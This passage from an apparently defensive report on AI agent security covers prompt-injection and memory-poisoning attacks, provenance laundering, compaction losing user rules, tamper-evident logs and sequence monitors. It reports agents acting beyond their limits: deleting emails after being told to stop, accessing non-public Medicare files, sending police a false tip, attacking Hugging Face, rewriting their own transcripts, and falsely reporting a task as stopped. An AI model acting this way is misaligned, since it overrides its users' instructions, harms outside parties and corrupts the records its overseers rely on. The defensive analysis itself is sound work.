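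**Context-to-Execution Integrity** (CXI) lets the model propose any action and checks each one just before it takes effect. Sensitive fields must have trusted sources or typed releases. The exact effect of any code or database command must match what the system authorised. The call itself also needs permission, and making the call uses up that permission. This last check is relevant to the double payment in Wu and colleagues' experiment. The second payment had the right account and amount, so a check on the arguments alone would have passed it.

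CXI also tracks what influenced a choice. If Harlow had two registered accounts and an email told the agent which to use, CXI would reject the account number, even though it came from a trusted source, because the email had determined the choice. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, models proposed an unauthorised value in 196 of 300 cases. A prompt explaining the policy reduced this to 67, so the checks were still needed.

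| | What it trusts | What it guarantees | Security in tests | Cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The user's request, the planning model, the interpreter and the policies | Outside text can't rewrite the program, and policies restrict its values. There is no full proof, and some secrets can leak | Most effective of ten defences against adaptive attacks | Policy checks halve completed banking tasks. None completed on AgentDyn |
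| FIDES | User messages, models, tool descriptions and policies | Enforces label policies, with a proof for its own agent loop | Stopped all AgentDojo attacks | Hiding data costs 6.3% with checks off |
| CXI | The policy, origin tracking, checking code, tools and host software | No action passes the gate without authority for its fields, effect and timing | No unauthorised action in 400 coding runs | 231 of the 400 runs succeeded, and 61 ended for lack of authorisation |

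The designs can't be ranked fairly by how much they reduce performance, because they were tested on different tasks and against different baselines. Of the other unsuccessful CXI runs, 73 produced output the system couldn't parse and 35 did the authorised work badly, so the checks didn't cause all the failures.

Tracking labels may also be possible without losing as many completed tasks as CaMeL does. Garby and colleagues built an agent with label checks always on, and it completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. A computer has also checked the proofs about the software that runs the agent. The test results cover only one set of banking tasks.

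### What labels leave open

Some tasks require untrusted data to influence what the agent does. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that one fixed sequence of tool calls can solve, regardless of the data, from tasks whose steps depend on the data. "Complete the tasks due today" is of the second kind. A strict policy prevents the agent from doing this work, and a policy loose enough to allow it also lets anyone who can edit the task list direct the agent.

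AgentDojo hardly tests this problem, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to Li, Wen and colleagues. Progent and DRIFT, two systems that restrict tool calls, kept attack success at or below 11% even on tasks where outside content determined the action. But Ma and colleagues note that on many of these tasks the two systems allowed only tools that read data. This restriction blocked attacks but also kept the agent from completing those tasks.

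Labels don't protect against false facts either. Suppose someone changes the amount on Harlow's invoice from $4,180 to $4,980. The invoice contains no instruction, the account comes from the register, and the policy accepts amounts up to $5,000 from emails, so the payment goes through. The policy can't refuse all untrusted amounts, because the amounts come from suppliers' invoices. It could require a match with the purchase order, but that only works if someone recorded the order correctly. Trusted sources can be wrong too. If the clerk mistypes the account number in the register, the policy still allows the payment because the register is labeled as trusted.

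Labels can also disappear when data moves to another system. Suppose the agent writes 8830 into a ledger that stores only the number. A second agent that reads the ledger might trust the number as company data. The same can happen if the first agent saves the number in its own memory. CXI treats unlabelled data as untrusted, which is safe but leads to more refusals. It works only if every route to an outside effect passes through its checks, so a single unprotected payment script can defeat it. Li and colleagues describe a related danger in systems with several agents, where an agent with few permissions can get a more privileged one to act for it.

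The last gap is in writing the policies, because someone has to decide which sources may fill each field of every tool. Santos-Grueiro's audit of 24 tools and other endpoints covered 149 fields, or about six each, so a company with 100 tools might have about 600 fields to classify. His first set of policies had 18 faults, half of them severe, including approvals in plain language and fields that accepted too much. He had designed the system, so an ordinary company would probably make more mistakes.

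Alternatively, software can work out the policy during a task, as Progent does. On AgentDyn, which has about 33 tools per task, Progent often assigned the wrong permissions and blocked almost every useful tool late in the task. It completed 6.7% of tasks with GPT-4o.

Even a complete set of label policies can miss harm spread over several calls. An $8,000 bill split into two $4,000 payments to a registered account passes both checks, and detecting the split requires a rule about the sequence of payments.

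### Can training make the model robust?

Li, Wen and colleagues consider training the more practical approach. On AgentDyn, Meta SecAlign completed 55% of tasks, more than any of the software-based limits, while attacks succeeded about 9% of the time. A trained model can also use context that a simple label leaves out, such as an email's domain or an instruction's place on a page. Developers could also train models on attacks that keep adapting. Nasr and colleagues note that this is the only kind of adversarial training that has given image classifiers meaningful robustness, although it protects only against the kinds of attack used in training.

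In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a model that outsiders can manipulate shouldn't enforce the rules that constrain it. They want every tool call, message and outside request to pass through a checkpoint that the agent cannot alter. But they don't think fixed rules are enough, because a rule can block contact with an unapproved service but can't easily determine whether a restaurant-booking service should receive a customer's medical details. They would therefore add software that judges the context, while keeping enforcement outside the agent.

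For actions like payments, the evidence supports assuming that someone can deceive the model. The 9% figure for Meta SecAlign comes from a fixed attack, and adaptive attacks beat the same defence 96% of the time on AgentDojo. Training still helps where label policies have to let untrusted data through, such as the amount on an invoice or the items on a to-do list. The software limits are strongest where a company can say in advance which sources it trusts, as it can for supplier bank accounts.

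## Protecting stored memories and summaries

A rule about which sources may supply an account number works only while the software has a record of where the number came from. Agents often lose that record when they save a fact for later. They can also lose instructions when they shorten a long conversation. Both losses happen after any check on incoming text has finished.

### One false note from March to April

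The wrong payment for Harlow Packaging started with a fake email. If the agent also tidies its notes along the way, the source disappears before the payment:

1. In March, the agent reads the email and saves a note: "Harlow has changed banks, new account ends 8830, source: email." A scanner checks the email for hidden instructions and finds none, because it contains none.
2. At the end of the month, the agent condenses its supplier notes, which developers call *consolidation*. The new entry reads "Harlow Packaging: account ending 8830, payment due in 30 days."
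3. In April, the agent looks up Harlow to pay a genuine invoice. It finds the entry, which now looks like the company's own record, and pays the account ending 8830.

Scanning the stored entry in April wouldn't help. The entry's only fault is that it is false, and a scanner couldn't detect that without Harlow's real account number.

Security researchers call this attack *memory poisoning*, but honest mistakes can corrupt an agent's memory too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes several failures that need no attacker. An old summary can override newer evidence because it matches the search better. Consolidation can drop the exact date or reference number that a later action needs. An agent can also start applying a procedure that worked once to situations it doesn't fit. If Harlow really did change banks and the agent's note still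 gave the old account, the agent might pay a closed account.

### How a summary hides its source

In the example, consolidation kept the account number and dropped the words "source: email". Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call this *provenance laundering* (provenance is the record of where data came from). In their example, a web page tells an agent to resume a particular workflow whenever it sets up a monitor, and the consolidated memory presents this as the user's own workflow. A filter would find nothing suspicious in the new text, but the instruction now seems to carry the user's authority.

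Memory consolidation can launder outside content, hiding where it came from, long before any harm is visible. In tests based on AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, the agent carried out the attacker's action in only 8.3% of cases, but 99% of the consolidated memories presented outside content as something more trustworthy, such as the user's history.

Xu and colleagues propose a rule that rewriting a claim must never raise its authority. For a claim q supported by sources o₁ to oₙ,

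authority(q) ≤ the lowest of authority(o₁), …, authority(oₙ)

The only exception is a confirmation that the platform itself has recorded for the same user, target, type of risk and scope. Information-flow systems track labels within a task, and the rule extends this tracking to long-term memory.

The *Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall* uses ordinary software to limit which actions a memory can support, based on its source. When the agent writes a memory, the platform records the source and trust level in separate fields that the model can't edit, so writing "confirmed by the user" in the memory doesn't make it more trusted. When the agent later proposes a tool call, the firewall identifies which memories support each argument, using memory identifiers or matching values such as account numbers. It then checks whether the least trusted of those memories is trusted enough for the risk of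 the call. An external source is enough for reading information, but payments, credential changes and other actions with outside effects need the user's confirmation.

Harlow's new account number would keep its "external" label however often the agent rewrote the note, so the firewall would hold the payment until the clerk confirmed it. A confirmed memory about Harlow's payment terms wouldn't release the payment, because it doesn't support the account number.

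With no defence, an agent using memories written by the larger Qwen2.5-14B took the unauthorised action in 93.3% of 30 synthetic attacks. With the firewall, it never did, and all 12 legitimate actions went through. These perfect scores alone are weak evidence, because every legitimate action came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did. Tests of partial versions are more informative. When Xu and colleagues kept source descriptions in the memory text but removed the final check, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time in one test. When they kept the check but removed the reliable source records, the check blocked every attack and every legitimate action.

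The firewall also depends on complete and authentic records. With 20% of the provenance missing, no attacks succeeded, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through.

### Tying authority to origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) identifies two more ways to make content from an untrusted source look reliable. A trusted tool can repeat an attacker's content, as when the company's document search returns the fake email. An attacker can also plant several versions of a claim so that they appear to confirm one another.

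Louck's design, *origin-bound authority*, uses software to record the channel through which each item arrived, and anything derived from an untrusted item stays untrusted. The agent can use an untrusted value in a payment only if two independent trusted sources support it, such as the company's register and a confirmation from the bank, or if the user authorises that exact payment. Each authorisation works once and covers one payee and amount, so an attacker can't switch the account after the user approves.

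Both a proof and experiments support the design. For the proof, Louck described the design in TLA+, a language that lets a program check every possible state of a system. The model has three memory slots, up to two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. The program checked all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which untrusted memory led to a consequential action without the required support. When the model instead evaluated memories by their content, the program found a way to break it: store an untrusted claim, paraphrase it and act on it.

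A further machine check shows that no single step can break the security property. Louck's argument that this holds for any number of memories and sessions was done by hand. The proof also assumes that the origin labels are correct, so it can't show that a company's email system assigns the right ones.

The experiments tested eight models on actions such as payments and data transfers. Laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 47% against a defence that follows recorded links back to a note's source, and 0% with origin-bound authority. In a test on Mem0, a memory framework for real deployments, attacks succeeded half the time without origin-bound authority and in none of 96 attempts with it.

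Louck wrote most of the attack scenarios and built simplified versions of the rival defences. The stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES assumes that stored memory is clean, so its poor score shows the danger of that assumption but doesn't measure how either system would perform. In a separate test, an attacker who controlled two independent trusted sources succeeded 67% of the time. The design also restricts only consequential actions, so a clerk who asked the agent for Harlow's account number and made the payment herself could still get 8830, although the answer should show that the number came from outside.

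### Poisoning a memory benchmark

A company can also screen memories as they arrive, or favour trusted ones when the agent searches. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested both defences in Aegis, an open-source memory product from Karunanidhi's own company, Quantify Labs.

The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answers to questions in long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language. One gave the user's number of Spotify playlists as 15 instead of 20. The 360 false exchanges made up about 1.2% of the collection and contained no instructions. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The false exchanges reused the wording of the questions, and for every question, a false exchange came first in the search results.

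Aegis's four-stage screening refused none of the 360. It caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in another test, so it wasn't simply a weak filter. It also wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious words. The 1.5% false-alarm rate that the paper's abstract reports alongside the 83.2% is for a version without the final, model-based stage.

The other defence ranks search results by a weighted sum whose main terms are

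w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question. Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks a trusted one when its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s, where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity. Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.175. The false memories had a similarity advantage of 0.32, and the defence failed as expected. Accuracy was 31.7%, against 30% with the trust weight off. If the weight made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 80% of the time (p = 0.80).

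Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, with a p-value of 0.0015. Two further collections revealed how the higher weight achieved this:

| What the untrusted memories contain | Accuracy, trust weight off | Shipped weight | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only false answers | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False answers and much more harmless content that answers nothing | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
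| The true answers, with no false ones anywhere | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

Ranking helped even when about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless. But in that test it also filtered out irrelevant material, so the 70% figure probably makes ranking look better than it is. When the correct answers were in untrusted memories, the higher weight removed all of them from the search results. Similarity can't exceed 1, so with a margin of 0.544 an untrusted memory can't outrank a trusted one that scores above about 0.46. This makes the weight almost a ban on untrusted memories, which would be a serious problem for the invoice agent because much of what it needs to know about suppliers arrives by email.

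Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, and suggests limiting the share of search results from untrusted sources. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two weights, one product and one similarity measure, and the proposed limit is untested. The limit would also do little for the invoice agent, since a single untrusted note can supply a wrong account. The results fit better with letting the agent find untrusted notes but restricting what it can do with them, as Xu and colleagues and Louck propose.

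### Why attack success rate can mislead

Most papers on agent security report how often attacks succeed. Karunanidhi objects that this attack success rate doesn't show whether a memory resisted an attack or was made useless by it, and doesn't measure how much a defence impairs the agent when nobody is attacking. A filter that hides all untrusted memories would have a very low attack success rate, even if the agent could then answer only 4.2% of questions.

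Karunanidhi's alternative is *utility retained*, or accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without one. For the undefended memory, this is 0.300 / 0.850, or about 35%. But it counts "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer as equal failures. When the filter hid the true answers, the agent admitted in 96.2% of its responses that it couldn't answer. An invoice agent can ask a clerk when it can't find Harlow's account, but it loses $4,180 if it finds the wrong one. A company needs to know how often attacks succeed, how much legitimate work the agent completes, and whether it stops or guesses when its memory fails.

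### When compaction drops an instruction

Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, can cause harm by leaving out a rule, even if it adds nothing false to the agent's context.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the alignment director at Meta AI, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to Fortune (2026), the workflow had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's own explanation, in a post that Willison quotes, is that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. It kept going after she told it to stop, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. Fortune reports that it deleted her entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

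Experiments have since reproduced the failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar inbox task 100 times. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 runs. It did so in 28 of the 75 runs where the summary dropped the instruction (about 37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction straight after compaction only reduced the number of runs with unauthorized deletions to 13. In at least one run, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, which may explain why a reminder wasn't enough.

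Summaries kept an average of 17% of such rules across several summarising methods and three kinds of conversation. Many of the test conversations were stitched together from separate ones, which could make an old rule look irrelevant. But retention was also low for rules from real coding tasks, where no method kept more than 28.6%.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders. No model broke a rule that was fully in view, but after compaction they broke rules 30% of the time. For five of the models, Chen had a separate model check whether the rule survived in the summaries, some of which attackers had tampered with. These models broke the rule 38% of the time when it was missing and never when it survived. Violations of company-specific rules rose most, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for dangerous actions that models tend to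 refuse anyway. Chen also forced the summaries to be very short, which made the problem worse. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%.

Developers who rely on benchmarks could easily miss this problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction barely changed task scores, because agents can reread their files. But a user's rules often exist only in the conversation, so agents can't recover them that way. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

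### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned constraints | Software copies rules word for word into the context after every compaction | The model can still disobey or believe a false cancellation |
| Enforcement outside the model | The tool refuses the action unless a separate record shows approval | Someone must express the rule in terms software can check |
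| Versioned memory | Software keeps old entries, with dates and sources, when the agent changes them | It doesn't show which version is true |
| Expiry | A note or approval stops counting after a set time | A false note can do harm before it expires |

In Chen's main tests, pinning reduced violations to zero, and the pinned rules took up only about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words. But it failed in 17% of cases when an attacker placed a forged message from the system's operator in the recent conversation, and adding a warning against such messages only reduced this to 10%. Pinning also requires someone to identify the rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect them from the user's messages, which preserved over 90% of the rules. The main model then chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of multiple-choice tests.

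Those figures are too low for an instruction like Yue's. An email tool that blocks any deletion without a recorded approval enforces the rule even if the model forgets it. The approval record has to be stored somewhere the agent can't write. Pinning is the better choice for rules that software can't easily enforce, such as "be tactful with Harlow".

Versioning would have kept the account ending 4471 alongside the one ending 8830, so a program could have flagged the conflict before the April payment. Expiry suits approvals better than facts or prohibitions. A 90-day expiry period wouldn't have prevented the harm from the false Harlow note, which occurred within weeks, and once a prohibition expires, the agent is free to do what it prohibited. Xu and colleagues allow confirmations to carry an expiry date or a spending limit, but tested only a plain yes or no.

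### Removing everything that came from a bad note

When Harlow calls on 6 May, the company can delete the entry with the false account number, but by then the agent may have copied the number into a monthly summary, a payment template or another agent's memory. Ding and colleagues include *deletion propagation* among the properties that an agent's stored state should have, so that a deleted record doesn't survive in records derived from it. They also found that research has focused more on storing and retrieving memories than on repairing them.

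If every record lists its sources, software can find the copies of the bad note. It starts with the note, adds every record that used it as a source, then adds every record that used one of those, and continues until it finds nothing new. The company can then quarantine the whole set and rebuild what it needs. Harlow's entry also contained correct payment terms, so the agent should rebuild it from the remaining sources, which is possible only if the company kept the original notes.

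Repair was easy in *Utility Under Attack* because the experiment recorded the identifier of every false memory it inserted. Karunanidhi could therefore restore the collection exactly, and the tested system made no summaries that might have spread the errors. A real victim has no such list. Links between records may also be incomplete because, as Louck points out, paraphrasing can break them. Searching for "8830" would find copies of the number, but not a lesson the agent drew from the episode, such as "accept bank changes by email".

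One answer is to treat everything the agent wrote while the false note was in its context as possibly corrupted. This would flag the lesson, but also a lot of sound work. For records that can trigger payments, quarantining too much and restoring entries after review still seems better, because one missed copy could misdirect the next payment.

After the company cleans the memory store, a session that is still running may have the number in its context or in a compacted summary, so the company has to restart the session without that context or summary. It also has to quarantine the March email. Otherwise, an agent that rereads the mailbox to rebuild Harlow's entry could save 8830 again.

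## Recording actions outside the agent's reach

To trace the wrong payment back to the fake email from March, the company needs records that the agent can't change. An agent's own account of its work is often incomplete, and in some products the agent can edit it. Other records leave things out too, so a company usually needs at least two and a way to match them.

### What one entry has to contain

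Suppose software outside the model writes an entry for every tool call. A full entry for the April payment might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48213, on 14 April at 10:32:07 by the log server's clock |
| Acting identity | The invoice agent, run 7 of that day, with its model version and its own bank credential |
| Authority used | The finance manager's standing permission to pay invoices up to $5,000, with no individual approval |
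| Tool and arguments | Send payment: $4,180 to Harlow Packaging, account ending 8830, reference 2291 |
| Result | Accepted by the bank as transaction T-90417 |
| Inputs | Amount: invoice 2291. Account: supplier note 118, condensed from note 97, which came from an email of 12 March |
| Handle for reversing | No direct reversal. Ask the receiving bank for a return, quoting T-90417, and correct ledger entry 5521 |
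| Link to the previous entry | Fingerprint of entry 48212 |

When Harlow calls on 6 May, a clerk can use this entry to find the email, search for other payments that relied on note 118, and stop the next one.

The identity field can identify the agent only if the agent has its own identity. If the agent logs in to the bank as the clerk, the bank's records will show the clerk paying a stranger. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems and finds that the agents have no identity of their own and act with the full authority of whoever runs them. In Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, an agent could delegate work to a helper agent, which could forge the line naming the sender of its report. The software that starts each agent should therefore fill in the identity field.

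It also helps to log the intended call before it runs and add the result to the same entry afterwards. An entry with no result is then a reason to check with the bank before retrying. That check could have prevented the double payment in the LangGraph experiment, where an attacker's server withheld the receipt.

### Linking an action to its cause

The inputs field is the hardest to fill in correctly. Software can list everything in the model's context at the time of the call, but that list might include forty documents, most of them irrelevant. It can also search those documents for the values in the call, which would trace 8830 to note 118. But this search misses an email that only influences the choice between two registered accounts, which is the kind of influence CXI tracks.

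If asked why it paid account 8830, the agent will generate an explanation that may be wrong. If the company has kept the full context, a better test is to rerun the decision several times without note 118 and see whether the agent still chooses that account. This test can mislead if two documents contain the same false number, because the agent can still take it from the other one when note 118 is removed.

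Li, Huang and colleagues put this link in their highest-priority group of open problems, together with a complete tool-call log that the agent can add to but not rewrite.

### Four places to keep the record

| Place | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model's transcript | What the model read and wrote, including tool results | What programs did after the agent started them, and whether tool results were true |
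| Scaffold | Each tool call, its exact arguments and any approval | Activity inside a program, and actions that bypass the scaffold |
| Operating system | Processes, files and network connections on the machine | The purpose of the task, and what happens on other companies' computers |
| Receiving service | The change that actually took place, such as a payment | The agent's inputs, and often the fact that an agent was involved |

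The transcript is the easiest record to get and the least reliable. Li, Huang and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI in isolated containers. In "bypass" mode, which switches off permission prompts, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI blocked the change, but only because it filters a certain kind of shell command, and it has no specific protection for the file. When a session resumed, all three loaded a forged record as a message from the user, in eight out of eight runs each. The tests show what the products allow, but they don't measure how often an agent would tamper with a transcript unprompted.

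An unaltered transcript can also be wrong. In the same experiments, Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success while the process kept running. The transcript would show the task as stopped, and the error would be visible only in the operating system's process list.

Similarly, a scaffold log might show that the agent ran a build script, but not that the script read a password file. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that operating-system logs capture the file access, but that an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same in them as a compromised agent writing a malicious one.

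The receiving service keeps its log on its own computers, so the log is good evidence against a faulty or dishonest account from the agent. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends treating the agent's account as a claim and checking it against that log. When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor holds the trajectory, and the services' logs may be the only evidence the customer has.

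For the invoice agent, the scaffold log and the bank's log are the most useful pair. A payment in the bank's log with no matching scaffold entry means something is paying by another route. Monitoring a coding agent that can run arbitrary commands also requires the operating system's record.

### How AgentSight joins the records

The open-source tool AgentSight combines a model's prompts and responses with a record of the agent's system activity, without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's core, the kernel. One of these programs attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, so AgentSight can read the prompts and responses as plain text. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter discards events from processes unrelated to the agent.

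AgentSight then uses three clues to connect a response from the model with what happened on the machine:

1. **Ancestry.** If the agent started a shell and the shell started a download program, the download belongs to the agent.
2. **Timing.** Events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response may have resulted from it.
3. **Matching text.** A file name, web address or command in the response may reappear in the system event.

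Process ancestry is strong evidence that the agent's process caused an event, but it doesn't identify which response led to it. Timing and matching text narrow the candidates, though a busy agent could produce several plausible matches.

In one case study, an agent had to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server as a supposed build step. AgentSight merged 521 events into a sequence of 37, from the web page to the upload. A second language model then rated the sequence as a likely attack.

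The other two cases concerned wasted work. One agent kept repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments, and a team of six coding agents delayed each other by competing for locked files. The three cases show that the joined record can be useful, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many attacks the tool misses or how often it raises false alarms.

In tests run three times with AgentSight and three times without, AgentSight slowed exploring a code repository by 3.4%, writing code by 4.9% and compiling by 0.4%. The average was 2.9%, which matches the paper's claim of less than 3%, but two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. The difference on the compiling task was a third of a second in a minute and a half, which could easily be noise.

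The overhead seems acceptable for a coding agent on the company's own machine. AgentSight would be less useful for the invoice agent, because the important change happens on the bank's computers. A company also can't install it on a vendor's servers. An agent with administrator rights could probably switch it off, so the records should go to another machine as soon as AgentSight produces them.

### What a tamper-evident log can and can't show

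An *append-only* log accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits or deletions. The scaffold can send entries to a separate server that only lets clients add entries, using a credential the agent never receives. Someone who controls that server could still alter the log, but a *hash chain* makes such changes detectable.

A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

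hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone changes 8830 to 4471 in entry 48213, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 48214. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later fingerprint, which takes seconds for anyone who controls the whole file. The company therefore has to regularly give a copy of the latest fingerprint to someone else, such as its auditor. If it does this every hour, a forger can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being detected. Deleting entries from the end of the file still leaves a valid chain, but these copies also expose the deletion.

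A valid chain doesn't prove the log is complete. If a forgotten script pays suppliers without going through the scaffold, those payments never enter the log, and the chain has no gap. The log can also preserve a false result, such as Claude Code's report that it had stopped a task. Li, Huang and colleagues note that agents sometimes claim to have run commands they never ran. A log built from the agent's own reports would include those false claims.

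Even if every field in the Harlow entry is accurate, someone skimming the log would see an ordinary payment. Comparing the log with the bank's records would catch missing or invented payments, but here both show $4,180 going to account 8830, so someone has to notice that the account number came from an email.

### How long two laboratories took to notice

Two incidents in 2026 show how long a harmful action can remain in a laboratory's records. In June, an experimental OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines gained access to non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting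 forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

| | OpenAI, Medicare portal | Anthropic, Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 19 June, Australian time | 18 July |
| Laboratory finds out | By 12 August, at most 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Laboratory notifies the agency | 10 September, at least 29 days after that | 7 October, 9 days after that |
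| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

The Australian dates come from government documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the access happened in June, and the fuller text in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) puts the discovery in mid-August. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports all three dates for the false tip from the police, who got the discovery date from Anthropic.

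The Mitiga executive gives delays of 72 days for Anthropic, counted only until it found the tip, and 84 days for OpenAI, counted until it notified the agency. The 84-day figure also seems to mix time zones. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, which was the date in the United States. The email arrived on 10 September in Australia, when it was still 9 September in San Francisco. The gap is 83 days if both dates are from the same country.

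OpenAI had records of the June run but found the breach only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. That attack prompted a review of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Better logging alone probably wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days much, because no person or program had read the logs.

The next 29 days of delay had a different cause. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying, and that it now considers it better to notify with partial information. The notification went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 35 hours later.

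Early notices can be wrong, as this one apparently was even after a month. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's later statement lists credentials among what the model retrieved. An affected organisation therefore needs its own logs to check the laboratory's account. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, searched its logs for activity beyond what the email described, but Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email.

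The Philadelphia police also had a record of the tip. After Anthropic contacted them, they found it in the website's files, marked as spam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The tip was written as if by a witness, so the police had little reason to suspect an AI model.

Both incidents happened during training or testing, and two disclosed cases are too few to establish a typical delay. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

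### What full recording costs

Recording everything takes more storage than it needs to if the software saves each prompt separately. Codex resends the whole conversation with every query, so if each step adds a units of text, saving every prompt over n steps takes

a(1 + 2 + … + n) = a × n(n + 1)/2

Saving only the new text at each step takes a × n space, where a is the average amount of text added per step and n is the number of steps. Over 200 steps, saving the whole prompt each time takes about 100 times as much space. The shorter record is enough to rebuild every prompt, as long as the software also saves the summary each time compaction replaces the conversation.

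Reading the records can be expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the week before the Australian hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models, running on some 7,000 specialised processors, review about 50 petabytes of data. That is about $3 per processor per hour, so most of the money probably goes on analysis rather than storage. A company with one invoice agent would pay far less, but it also has to decide how much of the log to read.

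A full record also collects private information. In tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, text from web pages stayed in the saved transcript after the task in all 15 runs, and deleting a memory file did not remove its contents from the transcript. When they asked agents to read a secret such as an access key, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. A log that stores all output would hold working keys, which anyone who broke into the log could use.

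Append-only logs make a customer's details harder to remove, because deleting them would break the chain. One solution is to encrypt the sensitive text, store it separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain. Destroying the encryption key then makes the text unreadable, and the chain still passes its checks. The fingerprint needs a secret random value mixed in, because otherwise a computer could recover an eight-digit account number by quickly trying all 100 million possibilities.

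The company also has to decide how long to keep the records. The Mitiga executive says that organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days, but cites no source. Under that policy, Services Australia would have had seven days left to examine its logs when OpenAI's email arrived, and the Philadelphia police would have had nine. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short action entries for a year or more and delete the full contexts sooner, though the company could then no longer rerun old decisions. Even in the Harlow case, which came to light fairly quickly, the company needs to have kept an email's contents for eight weeks, from 12 March to 6 May.

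## Checking sequences of actions against written rules

Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to read the company's confidential price list and to email suppliers. Each permission is reasonable, but an agent that reads the list and then emails a supplier can leak the prices. A check that looks at each action separately would allow both. To catch the leak before the email goes out, software has to read the log as the agent works and compare the whole sequence of actions with rules written in advance.

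The same failure can happen without an attacker. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G phone network and gradually lowers the priority of emergency services. Each change passes its own check, but the changes together make the network miss a required recovery time.

### From a rule to a verdict

A *monitor* is a program that reads a trajectory event by event and gives one of three verdicts on a rule:

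- **Satisfied:** the rule holds, whatever happens next.
- **Violated:** the rule is broken, whatever happens next.
- **Undecided:** the answer depends on what happens next.

A useful rule for the invoice agent is that every payment to an account must come after an independent confirmation of that account. In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, the rule is

□ ∀a (pay(a) → ◆ confirmed(a))

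The symbol □ means "at every point in the run", ∀a means "for every account a", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". Here, only a clerk's phone call to the supplier counts as confirmation. The table runs the rule on two short trajectories:

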